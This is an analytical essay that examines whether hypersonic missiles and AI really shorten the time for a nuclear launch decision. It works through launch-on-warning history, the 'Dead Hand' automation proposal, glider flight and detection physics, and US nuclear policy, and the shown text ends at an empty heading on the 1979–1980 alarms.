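# Do hypersonic missiles and AI really shorten the time for a nuclear decision?

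## Decision time and the claim that it is shrinking

A government that detects nuclear missiles flying towards it can fire its own before they land, or wait and retaliate with whatever survives. Strategists call the first option launch on warning (often "launch under attack") and the second riding out an attack. The National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group that publishes declassified records, dates launch on warning in American war planning to the late 1970s. A president who wants to launch on warning has to decide within minutes.

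Some writers on nuclear strategy argue that hypersonic weapons and artificial intelligence are together cutting those minutes so far that a human has too little time to decide. Hypersonic weapons fly through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. A few of these writers conclude that machines must take over part of the decision. People usually call the shrinking "time compression", but they use the term for several different quantities.

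### The sum

Flight time means the minutes from a missile's launch to its impact. Warning time means the minutes from the first detection of an attack to its first impact, so it is always somewhat shorter. Decision time is what remains of the warning time for the leader to choose, once crews have assessed the attack and once planners have set aside the minutes it takes to send an order and get the missiles away. In one line:

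decision time = flight time − (detection + assessment) − (sending the order + getting the missiles clear)

Detection here means the delay between the launch and the first sensor report. Assessment takes time because the American system requires confirmation. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes a requirement that warning rest on multiple independent sources, to reduce false alarms. In practice, a satellite senses the heat of the rockets, and then a radar picks up the objects themselves.

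For the last term, analysts at the research institute RAND estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles, the American land-based force, would reach high altitude "about seven minutes" after the president's decision. The table's figures for detection (two minutes) and assessment (five minutes) are assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to change.

| Attack (all figures in minutes) | Flight time | Detection | Assessment | Order and launch | Left to decide |
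|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile | 30 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 16 |
| Submarine missile | 15 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 |

The calculation is a simplification. Hays thinks a satellite report alone might be enough to wake the president, who could then follow the assessment as it came in. RAND's figure of seven minutes is also open to dispute. The National Security Archive also published a 1970s study in which analysts at the contractor McDonnell Douglas allowed 11 minutes for launch crews to carry out the order and another four to transmit and decode it. Replacing RAND's seven minutes with those 15 leaves eight minutes in the land-based case and minus seven in the submarine case. Bruce Blair, who served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, told the Archive that the analysts were wrong and that crews needed three minutes at most. With four minutes for transmission and decoding, that makes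 at most seven, roughly the same as RAND's figure.

The submarine row needs a further caution because, according to the Archive, Soviet submarine missiles of that period were not accurate enough to threaten the silos. The Minutemen would therefore not have been lost in 15 minutes, but the president, the command posts and the communications might have been. The deadline in such an attack is the moment after which nobody can send the order, and it can come very early. A 1981 Pentagon report put the time between the first submarine missile breaking the surface and the first attacks on command and communications at 3.5 minutes. The report found no combination of systems and procedures fast enough to assess the warning, reach a decision and send out the order in that time. The Reagan administration's response included a push for better command and communications systems.

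So the Pentagon had a version of this sum that came out below zero nearly forty years before anyone blamed hypersonic weapons for it.

### Shorter flights, longer warning

Flight times fell in two steps. Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States, but land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine missiles to about 15. Around 1960, with only the first of those missiles in prospect, the National Security Council was already studying whether the United States should revise its doctrine because of "decreased reaction time".

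Warning time for land-based missiles then increased. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' notice of an attack. Satellites introduced in the early 1970s gave between 25 and 30 minutes, even though the missiles were no slower, because they could detect a rocket's plume as it climbed. If assessment took five minutes and order and launch took seven, as the table assumes, a president would have had about three minutes to decide with radar alone and 16 with satellites.

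An attack from submarines close to the coast still left little time, since the 1960s radars built to detect one were expected to give only three to seven minutes of warning. Even so, the record does not show a steady decline from hours to seconds. Better sensors restored much of the warning time for land-based missiles without putting machines in charge.

Officials also disagreed about how much time was enough. In 1961 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, assured a senator in writing that 15 minutes was enough for the government to assess the warning, convene the president and his advisers, transmit the order, and launch every bomber on alert and part of the missile force. By one account, he later told a general that the United States would never launch on warning while he held office.

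### Lowther and McGiffin's argument

The modern claim got its most discussed statement in August 2019. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in deterrence, published an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on national security. The title alludes to Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system with the nickname Dead Hand, which would have let a few officers in a bunker trigger a retaliatory launch if the leadership had been killed. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, reason roughly as follows:

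1. New Russian and Chinese weapons will arrive sooner than the old ones, or will arrive unseen.
2. American leaders must detect an attack, decide on a response and direct it before those weapons strike.
3. In the time that remains, people working with the existing command system will be too slow.
4. The United States may therefore need a system based on artificial intelligence, with responses the president has approved in advance, which detects the attack, selects the response and directs it.

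The first premise combines two separate effects. A faster missile shortens the flight time, and a stealthy one delays detection. The stealthy missile may be slow, since most land-attack cruise missiles are subsonic, according to an intelligence assessment that the two men quote. Their list of worrying weapons even includes Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied within a month in *Whither Skynet?* (2019). He denied that the new weapons had changed the strategic picture and argued that Russia's hypersonic glider is slower over a long route than an ordinary missile.

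Lowther and McGiffin write that a president may have "at most, six minutes" to decide, but they show no arithmetic for it. Earlier in the article they quote a RAND engineer who says that six minutes might pass between the launch of a hypersonic cruise missile and its impact. That is a flight time, and the same attack could not also leave six minutes to decide, since a six-minute flight would leave minus eight minutes in the table above. Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, recorded in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, put the president's decision time at "three to seven minutes" during a false alarm in November 1979. Gates relied on Brzezinski's retelling, so this is not an official planning figure, but it makes it hard to read Lowther and McGiffin's six minutes as evidence that decision time has shrunk.

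They acknowledge that compression "is not a new phenomenon" and describe the sequence from bombers to submarine missiles. They argue that the difference now is that officials can no longer be confident of acting in time, as they once were. That earlier confidence was weaker than they suggest, if the 1981 report is any guide.

They also list three alternatives to automation. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike and still retaliate, for instance by moving its land-based missiles out of silos and onto roads and railways. It could watch for signs that an enemy was preparing to attack and strike first, a policy they call "antithetical to American values" but possibly better than destruction. Or it could place missiles near its adversaries' borders and coasts to put them under the same time pressure and bring them to negotiate. Artificial intelligence is the fourth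 option. They think software that merely helped people detect an attack and pick a plan would ease the problem only "to a small degree", so they propose preset responses.

The first alternative somewhat weakens the argument. If the country can withstand an attack and still retaliate, premise 2 no longer holds, and no president has to choose in six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin object that many Americans would die and the leadership itself might be lost. That is a serious objection, but it makes the deadline depend on policy as well as missile speeds. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, made much the same point to Field (2019) in *Strangelove redux*, saying that a country with a secure second strike can probably absorb some variation in speed.

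Lowther (2019) answered the critics that October in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complaining that they had attacked a straw man. He wrote that the original article's title was there to draw readers in and that artificial intelligence was only one of four possibilities. The article partly supports him, since it says "may need" and its conclusion leaves the choice among the options open. But artificial intelligence is the only option that the two authors present as able to overcome the problem, and Field read them as favouring it. In March 2024 War on the Rocks published a second article by the pair, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

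The reply is more useful for its definition of the deadline. Lowther defines "attack time compression" as the loss of time for leaders to detect, decide and direct before an enemy strikes. He worries in particular that communications will fail first, both the peacetime network and the hardened one behind it. Cyber attacks or an electromagnetic pulse could bring that failure forward without any fast missile. The Pentagon had the same worry in 1981, and it is a better argument than the one about hypersonic speed. But its obvious remedy is sturdier communications, although Lowther doubts that modernisation alone would be enough.

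### The claim today, and its two meanings

Opponents of nuclear weapons make the same claim. In *Speed Over Certainty* (winter 2025), Philip Carrey, a research fellow at the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, warns that the half-hour of warning from the Cold War "could soon be less than ten minutes". That half-hour is for land-based missiles. Submarine missiles, which have been around for decades, give about 15 minutes, so the drop from them would be smaller. Carrey does not say where the ten-minute missile would be launched or where it would land.

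On the deterrence side, Christopher Stone, a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, goes further in his essay on artificial intelligence and hypersonic weapons. It appears in the June 2026 issue of the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier*, by Schneider, Sokolski and colleagues. Stone describes decision windows shrinking from hours to thirty minutes to under fifteen, and suggests that "in some scenarios" they may shrink to "mere seconds", but he doesn't work through any such scenario. He also insists on keeping a human in the loop, which is hard to reconcile with a window that short, since a person with only seconds to decide could do little except approve what the machine proposed.

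Carrey and Stone both believe that decision time is shrinking, but they disagree about what to do. Carrey wants transparency, restraint and talks with Russia and China, while Stone wants missile defences and a stronger ability to strike enemy forces.

Stone's countdown comes partly from conflating two meanings of "compression". It can mean that the leader has less time because the missile arrives sooner or the sensors detect it later. It can also mean that crews and computers finish their work faster, which leaves the leader more time to decide. If software cut the assessment in the table from five minutes to two, the leader in the submarine case would have four minutes to decide instead of one.

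Much of what officials and analysts now say about artificial intelligence (AI) belongs to the second kind. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told the Senate in 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" (quoted in Hays). In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) suggests that AI could help analysts process warning data more quickly and rule out false alarms, though she doubts that it can judge the political context of a launch.

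The time needed for a decision is easy to confuse with the time available. In November 2026 the New York Times reported on more than a hundred Chinese military studies, and Stanciuc (2026) summarised the findings in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing had written that the United States could cut its decision-making process from between 15 and 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". That is a reduction in the time Washington needs. The line under the headline warned that nuclear decision time could shrink to 90 seconds, which sounds as if a president would have only that long to choose. The Chinese researchers also have reason for alarm, because an opponent who can find and strike their missiles faster may leave Beijing with less time available.

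Some arguments about automation do not depend on how much time leaders have to decide. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state might automate its launches to make its nuclear threats more believable.

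## Do hypersonic missiles arrive sooner or with less warning?

Lowther and McGiffin start their case for automation with the claim that some weapons now arrive sooner or undetected. Other writers add that a defender cannot tell where a hypersonic missile is heading. These claims need to be tested separately.

The term "hypersonic missile" covers two kinds of weapon. A hypersonic cruise missile has an air-breathing engine that powers it all the way. A large rocket carries a hypersonic glide vehicle to the edge of space, and the vehicle then glides the rest of the way without an engine. Russia has deployed an intercontinental glide vehicle, Avangard, since 2019. The word "hypersonic" is a little misleading, since ordinary ballistic warheads also fly at hypersonic speed, up to about 20 times the speed of sound.

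### Speed

A glider's flight has six phases. A rocket launches the vehicle, which then coasts above the atmosphere much as a warhead would. It falls back into the air, pulls out of its dive, glides nearly level at a height of 40 to 50 km, and finally dives at the target. A ballistic warhead on its usual arc climbs more than 1,000 km, so it travels further than the glider, but it meets almost no air until the end. The glider loses speed to drag along most of its path.

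Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, calculated which effect wins. They gave a glider and a ballistic missile the same rocket, an American Minotaur IV, and the same payload of 1,000 kg. Their glider begins to glide 10.1 minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at a speed of 6.1 km/s. For a nearly level glide, their equations reduce to a short rule:

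speed lost per second = (g − v²/r) ÷ (L/D)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, v is the glider's speed, r is its distance from the centre of the Earth, and L/D is its lift divided by its drag, which Tracy and Wright set at 2.6. The term v²/r appears because, at several kilometres per second, the ground curves away beneath the glider, so it needs less lift to stay up. The glider loses about 1.5 m/s every second at 6.1 km/s, but about 3.2 m/s every second at 3 km/s, because it needs more lift at the lower speed and more lift brings more drag. A glider that starts at 6 km/s loses half its speed over about 6,000 km.

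Their graph gives roughly these arrival times, in minutes after launch:

| Distance | Glider | Ballistic missile, usual arc | Ballistic missile, depressed trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 km | 19 | 25 | 17 |
| 8,100 km | 26 | 30 | 23 |
| 8,500 km | 28 | 31 | 24 |

The glider arrives three to six minutes sooner than a missile on the usual arc, but two to four minutes later than one on a depressed trajectory, which is a low, flat ballistic path.

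General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, made the best-known official claim that hypersonic missiles arrive sooner. He told senators in 2019 that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes and a hypersonic weapon could take half that or less, "depending on where it is launched from". Tracy and Wright object that the 15-minute figure applies to a weapon based much closer to the United States. A ballistic missile fired from the same place would also arrive sooner.

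The model takes its lift-to-drag ratio from flight tests of HTV-2, an experimental American glider. Tracy and Wright concede that this ratio is relatively low, and Avangard's may be higher. But by the rule above, doubling the ratio would save only about a minute and a half over 8,100 km, so the glider would still arrive slightly later than a missile on a depressed trajectory. Other assumptions favour the glider. The model assumes that it flies straight, although turning would slow it, and that the ballistic missile carries a heavier load than it needs to. With a 500 kg warhead, the missile would cover 8,500 km on a depressed trajectory in about 21 minutes.

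Defenders of the American programme objected that the model covers only long-range gliders, a subset of what the Pentagon is building (Defense News, *In support of US hypersonic system development*, 2021), and that its physics does not apply to hypersonic cruise missiles (Breaking Defense, 2021). Both points are correct, but neither supports the claim that a missile from Russia would now reach America in much less time.

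A better objection is that an attacker need not use a depressed trajectory. A planner who has counted on the usual arc loses a few minutes to a glider, though even that is uncertain. In *Hypersonic Technology*, an article for an American Air University journal, Terry and Cone (2020) cite an estimate by James Acton and colleagues that satellites would give up to 30 minutes' warning of an intercontinental ballistic missile and slightly more of a glider. The two estimates differ on which weapon gives less warning, but the difference is small in both.

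### Visibility to satellites

A glider that arrived no sooner could still cut warning time if sensors missed it. They would detect the launch, because the rocket is as bright as any other of its size. The dispute is over whether they would also detect the glider once it is gliding. In 2020 the Pentagon's head of research described hypersonic targets as "20 times dimmer, or more" than those its satellites could track. Tracy and Wright reply that officials compared the glider with a rocket plume, but should have compared it with the faintest object the sensors can detect.

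Air friction heats the glider's skin to more than 1,000°C, so it glows in the infrared. Tracy and Wright estimate that the older American warning satellites, the Defense Support Program, can detect a source as faint as about 20 kilowatts per steradian (the power radiated in a given direction). They use a threshold of 6 for the newer Space-Based Infrared System. At those thresholds, the older satellites would follow a glider that started at 6 km/s for the first 19 minutes of its glide, and the newer ones would follow it for nearly the whole glide. When the newer satellites lost sight of it, the glider would have slowed to 1.6 km/s and could still swerve about 200 km sideways and travel about 400 km forward, so the defender would know the target to within an area the size of Pennsylvania.

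Candler and Leyva (2022) challenged these results in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*. They simulated the airflow in more detail and found that the glider would emit less infrared light. In a response under the same title, Tracy and Wright (2023) agreed that the new data were useful but noted that the lower emissions were still above the detection threshold of modern American sensors.

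The correction could matter more for the older satellites than for the newer ones. When the glider in the original model has slowed to 4 km/s, it emits about 25 kilowatts per steradian in the older satellites' waveband, barely above their detection threshold. In the newer satellites' band it emits about 200, more than thirty times their threshold. The finding for the newer satellites could therefore hold despite a large error, while the 19-minute figure might not. A poor viewing angle near the poles could also halve the signal the older satellites receive, and missiles from Russia to the United States fly over the Arctic. The newer satellites' threshold is an estimate from a 2004 physics study of a notional system, because the real threshold is secret.

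### Radar and the late second report

The sceptics' case is weaker for radar, because the curve of the Earth hides low, distant objects from most ground radars. In ideal conditions, a radar at sea level could detect a warhead 1,000 km up from about 3,700 km away, but a glider 50 km up from only about 800 km. Tracy and Wright put the limit for gliders at a few hundred kilometres. If a radar near the target detects a glider 400 km away, when drag has slowed it to 2.5 km/s, the glider will hit 160 seconds later. The radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning of a ballistic missile.

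For a country without warning satellites, those 160 seconds could be all the warning it gets. The United States and Russia have had such satellites since the 1970s. China was reportedly still developing its own, with Russian help, when Tracy and Wright published their model.

The difficulty for the United States is that it requires independent confirmation, so it must wait for radar to back up its satellites. In *Hypersonic Glide Vehicles*, a brief for the Deep Cuts Commission, an arms-control group, Fetter, Thies and Mizin (2024) calculated how this affects the time a president has to decide. They chose the case most favourable to radar, an attack from the Russian base at Dombarovsky on the missile silos at Minot, North Dakota, because the route passes almost directly over an American radar at Thule in Greenland. They assumed that the president must give the order at least nine minutes before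 impact.

| Minutes after launch | Ballistic warhead, usual arc | Glider |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Thule radar detects the attack | 9 | 18 |
| Last moment to order a launch | 23 | 20 |
| Impact at Minot | 32 | 29 |
| **Time left after radar detection** | **14** | **2** |

This is the best evidence that hypersonic weapons shorten decision time, and 12 minutes is a serious loss. But only three of those minutes come from the glider's earlier arrival, and the other nine come from waiting for the radar. A president who could act on the satellite report alone would have 22 minutes to decide if the weapon were a ballistic warhead and 19 if it were a glider, minus the time taken to assess the report.

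Fetter and colleagues call the importance of the delay "unclear". Russia would need hundreds of gliders to threaten most of the 400 American silos. If it built them, Washington might accept two infrared reports instead of one infrared and one radar, with different satellites detecting the launch and the glide. That would recover most of the lost time, though the reports would be less independent because both would rely on detecting heat. Their table also leaves out the depressed trajectory. A warhead on that path flies much lower than usual, so radar should pick it up later too, and ballistic missiles may already have been able to cause part of the 12-minute loss. Radar may not help at all on some routes, because Russia's Sarmat missile could carry warheads or gliders over the southern hemisphere, away from the north-facing radars.

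The United States is building satellites that could supply the second infrared report. In February 2024 it launched two prototypes for tracking manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, according to Shephard Media's *Australia looks towards space with force restructure, investment and training*. The Space Development Agency, part of the US Space Force, has also put eight demonstration tracking satellites into low orbit and plans 28 for its first operational generation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SDA’s First Operational Data Satellites Launch Successfully* reported in September 2025 that the first batch would go up early in 2026. In mid-2026 OutRocket's launch listing, *SDA Tranche 1 Tracking Layer A*, still showed one of the five launches as planned for the first half of 2027, so the 28 satellites will not all be in orbit this year.

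Congress's auditors doubt that the programme will deliver what it promises. In *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), the GAO urged the Space Development Agency to be more realistic and open about the risks to delivery, and noted that each generation of satellites needs replacing about five years after launch. In July 2026, the agency nevertheless ordered another 36 tracking satellites for a later generation.

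### Six minutes from where?

The six-minute flight time that Lowther and McGiffin quote is for a hypersonic cruise missile, which Tracy and Wright did not model. At high altitude, five times the speed of sound is about 1.5 km/s, so a missile at that speed covers 540 km in six minutes. An ordinary subsonic cruise missile also takes six minutes to reach a target 90 km away.

The short flight requires a nearby launcher, which for an attack on the United States probably means a ship, submarine or aircraft off the coast. A flight that short could reach Washington but not the silos at Minot, which are more than 1,000 km from the sea. Fetter and colleagues note that developers have generally kept hypersonic cruise missiles to ranges of 1,000 km or less, for uses such as attacking ships, because long flights at low altitude overheat them. Terry and Cone cite an estimate of 16 minutes' satellite warning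 against such missiles, which at the same speed implies a launcher about 1,400 km away. They also put the flight time of a submarine's ballistic missile at about five minutes "in many scenarios", so an enemy able to bring a launcher within 540 km of Washington has had an equally quick weapon for decades.

Stealthy cruise missiles support Lowther and McGiffin's argument better than hypersonic missiles do. They fly low, follow the terrain and take roundabout routes to avoid radar, and they have no large rocket for a satellite to detect. A subsonic one might fly for two hours and still give its target only minutes of warning, or none. Lowther and McGiffin suggest that an attacker could use such missiles first, to disable parts of the command system. But if the president receives no warning, a faster response would not help, while better sensors would.

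### Not knowing the target

The defender can work out where a ballistic warhead will land, usually 10 to 20 minutes before it arrives. A glider can turn for most of its flight, so officials may spend minutes working out whether its target is an airfield or the capital. That could prolong the assessment, but it does not change the glider's flight time or when it is detected.

Steve Fetter, a professor of public policy at the University of Maryland, co-wrote two rather different assessments of this danger within a year. In the Deep Cuts brief, he and his co-authors warned that a country might mistake a limited strike for an attack on its missiles, command posts or warning radars, and fire before it lost them. The high price of gliders could add to the fear, because few commanders would use one on a minor target. By December, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) called the effect "unclear" in *Emerging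 technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. They argued that uncertainty about the target is dangerous only to a country that retaliates before the warheads land, and that an unsure government might have more reason to wait.

The second judgement seems too hopeful for a crisis in which leaders expect to lose their forces. Still, it is right that the danger depends on a policy of early launch.

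### Verdicts on stability

Strategists call a nuclear balance stable when neither side could gain by striking first. Most published assessments conclude that hypersonic weapons leave the balance between the largest nuclear powers roughly unchanged. Terry and Cone call the weapons an evolution because ballistic missiles are already as fast and can overwhelm defences by number. They were asking specifically about American nuclear gliders, and their technical comparison is limited because their charts compare one experimental vehicle with missiles in service. Fetter and Sankaran think gliders could even improve stability, because they fly too low for interceptors that hit warheads in space, which should make Russia and China more confident that they could retaliate. However, Fetter's two papers add no independent evidence about speed, because both use flight times from Tracy and Wright.

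*Technology Acquisition and Arms Control* (2022) argues that the spread of hypersonic weapons could speed up nuclear decisions and make war more likely, and that governments short of time might let lower-ranking officers retaliate without approval. Its examples include sudden attacks in the Baltics and on Taiwan, where a quick strike on air defences could help an invader win before reinforcements arrived.

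Missiles fired over regional distances leave very little time to decide. Russia's air-launched Kinzhal has a range of up to 2,000 km, which it would cover in about 11 minutes at ten times the speed of sound. Carrey's warning of less than ten minutes is plausible for a European city closer than that to the launch point. But Fetter and colleagues classify Kinzhal as an aero-ballistic missile, a variant of the ground-launched Iskander, and Ukrainian forces have shot some down. Europe is exposed mainly because it is close to Russia.

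The same confusion appears in writing on the Pacific. SLDinfo's *Hypersonic Weapons and Strategic Competition* (2025), which argues for deploying American hypersonic weapons across the region, praises their ability to hit targets thousands of miles away in "minutes rather than hours". The contrast is fair for bombers and older cruise missiles, but ballistic missiles have been able to do this for more than 60 years.

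Montgomery and Yoshihara (2023), in *Speeding Toward Instability*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments in Washington, examined the rivalry between the United States and China. They considered three feared routes to nuclear war:

- American conventional strikes might make China fear for its nuclear arsenal.
- The United States might turn to nuclear weapons to avoid losing a conventional war.
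- China might attempt a disarming first strike.

They found none of them especially plausible, chiefly because China's growing arsenal makes its forces harder to destroy. A Chinese first strike would have to destroy the American silos and bombers and still leave China enough weapons to deter American submarines from retaliating. Even a glider that came from orbit and killed the American leadership without warning would not do that.

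They worry more about China's regional missiles, such as the DF-17 and DF-26. The DF-17 carries a glider about 2,500 km and may be able to carry a nuclear warhead. The DF-26 is a nuclear-capable ballistic missile with a range of about 4,000 km. China could threaten limited nuclear strikes with these missiles to keep the United States and its allies out of a war over Taiwan. The threat would be much the same if the DF-17 were also a ballistic missile.

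## Must leaders decide before the warheads land?

A missile with a flight time of 30 minutes sets a 30-minute deadline only for a government that intends to retaliate before it lands, which is called launch on warning. A president who waits until after the attack can find out where the warheads fell, who fired them and which American forces survived, and can retaliate hours or days later. Governments want the option to launch on warning because they fear that their missiles will not survive in their silos, or that nobody with the authority to order retaliation will be left alive.

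### The case for launching early

Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who advised the White House on science, suggested to President Eisenhower in June 1959 that the United States would have time to fire its missiles "before they are destroyed" if sensors could detect Soviet missiles as they took off. The accuracy of the Soviet missiles would then hardly matter, since they would hit empty silos.

Later supporters cared less about firing the missiles than about what Moscow expected. Harold Brown, a former secretary of the Air Force, told Henry Kissinger in 1970 that being able to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make an attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition, according to papers published by the National Security Archive. Brown admitted that it was no "sure tactic" and did not necessarily want it as doctrine. As President Carter's secretary of defense, he supported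 a launch-under-attack option, which entered the war plan in October 1979.

The physicist Richard Garwin also made a moral argument for launch on warning. *'Launch On Warning'* (Schaefer, 1981), a hostile article in the magazine Science for the People, reports that under his version the United States would aim none of its land-based missiles at Soviet silos, so it could not use them for a disarming first strike. Garwin accepted that some risk of error would remain and thought it worth taking.

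A deterrent of this kind works as long as the attacker cannot rule it out, whatever the president would do. RAND's analysts reasoned this way in 1975. They wanted the United States to have the capability but advised against announcing it, and they did not think the survival of land-based missiles was important enough to justify "such an awesome commitment" as a decision to use it. Similarly, under President Reagan's 1981 nuclear directive, the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but it had to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about its response.

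Bluff alone would be unlikely to produce that uncertainty. Bruce Blair recalled practising launch on warning "a hundred times" as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974. A president under pressure is probably more likely to launch on warning if the war plan includes that option and crews have trained for years to fire quickly.

### The case against

Robert McNamara, who reportedly ruled out launching on warning, preferred to buy more missiles, even if that meant "a force of 10,000 Minuteman ICBMs". In 1962 he turned down the Air Force's plan for warning satellites, partly because he thought hardened silos made early warning less important.

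Other officials worried that nobody can call a missile back. Around 1960 the National Security Council's planners doubted that American doctrine would allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles based on a warning system alone. Bombers can return after takeoff, so launching them, though urgent, does not commit the president to nuclear war. Reagan's directive kept this distinction and required the United States to be ready to launch its bombers on warning.

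Paul Nitze, a veteran hawk and arms negotiator, said in 1970 that launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" during a "time of intense crisis". But he thought vulnerable silos might still force the United States to adopt it, unless the country acquired a first-strike capability or moved its missiles to sea. Fred Iklé, who ran the arms control agency under President Ford, called the practice "accident prone". Schaefer quotes William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief under Carter, as saying that it "amounts to turning over the decision to start World War III".

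A 1978 Pentagon study accepted that a president "could decide to retaliate in a few minutes" but added that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." The study agreed with Brown that the option of retaliating so quickly might deter an attack, but rejected it as a way of keeping the missile force effective if deterrence failed.

In the autumn of 1979 William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, asked for the new option to come out of the war plan. His memorandum made three objections:

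- The warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that the silos were under attack.
- The plan aimed the missiles at "empty Soviet silos" and some conventional military targets.
- If the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the first explosions would destroy many of the American warheads that followed.

The second objection would hold even if warning were perfect. The United States would launch its missiles early to save them, then use them up on empty Soviet silos. The objection is weaker against a partial Soviet attack, which would leave some silos loaded, and Garwin's scheme avoids it by aiming at other targets. As far as the record shows, Odom's memorandum went no further than Brzezinski.

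The Soviet Union seems to have adopted launch on warning late. According to the Archive, its leaders at first thought this option impossible because their warning systems were too poor, and they planned to retaliate after riding out an attack. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as warning improved. So better sensors gave leaders more time, but also made possible a policy that required them to decide before the warheads landed.

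### Could the missiles have escaped?

McDonnell Douglas's analysts, whose launch timings Blair disputed, also examined how an attacker might defeat the policy. Their *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971) describes a "pindown" attack. Soviet submarines would explode warheads about 25 nautical miles up, slightly north of the silos, and the X-rays would disable any Minuteman that took off. The rest would have to stay in their silos until the more accurate Soviet land-based missiles arrived to destroy them.

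On a depressed trajectory, the first submarine warhead could be in place 10 to 12 minutes after launch. Even if the president decided instantly, the first Minuteman could not leave for 19 minutes. Using Blair's figure of three minutes for the launch crews instead of 11 would cut the total to about 11 minutes. But a Minuteman would remain in danger for another two and a half minutes of flight, so it would probably still be too late.

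The X-rays last only microseconds, so to keep the missiles in their silos, the submarines would have to explode two warheads every 50 seconds over some of the missile fields. The analysts calculated that 20 minutes of this would take about 600 submarine missiles close to the American coast, and they expected it to be several years before the Soviet Union could do it. Launch on warning might therefore have saved much of the force, but only if the president was available and decided at once. The analysts wrote that after a surprise attack, assembling the leaders and working out who was in charge "could consume hours".

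Congress faced the same question when it was deciding where to base the new MX missile. The Congressional Research Service (1981) listed nine proposals for dealing with the vulnerability of land-based missiles, and launch on warning was only one of them. The others included defending the missiles, moving them among many shelters, putting them on aircraft or small submarines, and relying on bombers and submarines alone.

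*MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, found five ways of basing the missile that looked feasible, all with serious risks, high cost or other large drawbacks. Its chapter *Command, Control, and Communications (C3)* compares launch under attack with the other four: mobile basing in shelters without missile defences, the same basing with them, small submarines, and aircraft. Command and communications made up a major part of the cost only for launch under attack. Under the other four, the missiles are supposed to survive for a time without orders. Under launch under attack, they escape destruction only if the warning reaches the president and the order reaches the crews before impact.

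### Official policy since 2024

The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), which the Biden administration sent to Congress that November, says that the United States can launch while under attack but does not need to for its threat of retaliation to be credible. The president's guidance also told the department to keep reducing any pressure to launch under attack. An argument for automation that assumes the president must launch before impact therefore contradicts stated American policy.

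The silo-based missiles are still on daily alert. George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama criticised this posture or the planning behind it, but neither ended the alert. As long as the missiles can be launched within minutes, a president can choose to launch before incoming warheads land, whatever the policy says, and advisers can press for it.

The wording may also change. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, described a "sort of relook at the employment guidance", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). Colby reportedly wants less emphasis on "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy as much of an enemy's nuclear force as possible.

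The Arms Control Association argues in *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) that this requirement gives Russia and China a reason to fire sooner in a crisis, before American weapons can reach their missiles. The association campaigns for disarmament, but Nitze made the same argument about the threat Soviet missiles posed to American silos. If the argument is right, the United States could give its rivals more time by changing its own targets.

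### A first strike on the leadership

The strongest reason to decide early is that an attack might kill the president or leave a living president unable to reach the forces; the threat to silos matters much less. Lowther and McGiffin raise this fear, and the Pentagon's 1981 finding about the first 3.5 minutes of a submarine attack shows that it is plausible.

Submarines are part of the answer because some are always at sea, where a strike on the silos and command posts does not reach them. They still need an order, but it can be very short. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's chapter, a 20-bit message can distinguish more than a million preplanned orders, so even a slow radio link can carry it. Very low frequencies penetrate seawater, and aircraft trailing long antennas can transmit on them after the ground stations are destroyed.

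Airborne command posts are meant to replace the centres on the ground. In 1981 the president had a modified Boeing 747, and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, kept a command aircraft in the air at all times. If the president died, authority would pass to a successor. Blair also described instructions that gave top commanders some power to act in advance, which would help guarantee retaliation but also let more people start it.

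These arrangements leave difficult gaps. The aircraft that would have relayed orders to the MX could fly for about 14 hours, after which its crew would have to work from whatever airfield survived. The president might never reach the 747. The 1978 Pentagon study called for a way to transfer authority quickly to a "properly briefed and survivable figure" if communications with the president failed, but no exercise can show convincingly that this would work if Washington were destroyed.

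Even so, firing sooner is a poor remedy. A president killed in the fourth minute cannot use a six-minute decision window. If finding the successor takes two hours, it is too late to launch on warning, but submarines can still retaliate. An early launch could at most destroy weapons the enemy had not yet fired, and would not protect people from warheads already in flight. The threat to the leadership is a good reason to ensure that successors and radio links survive, and perhaps to delegate authority, though that has its own dangers.

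### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

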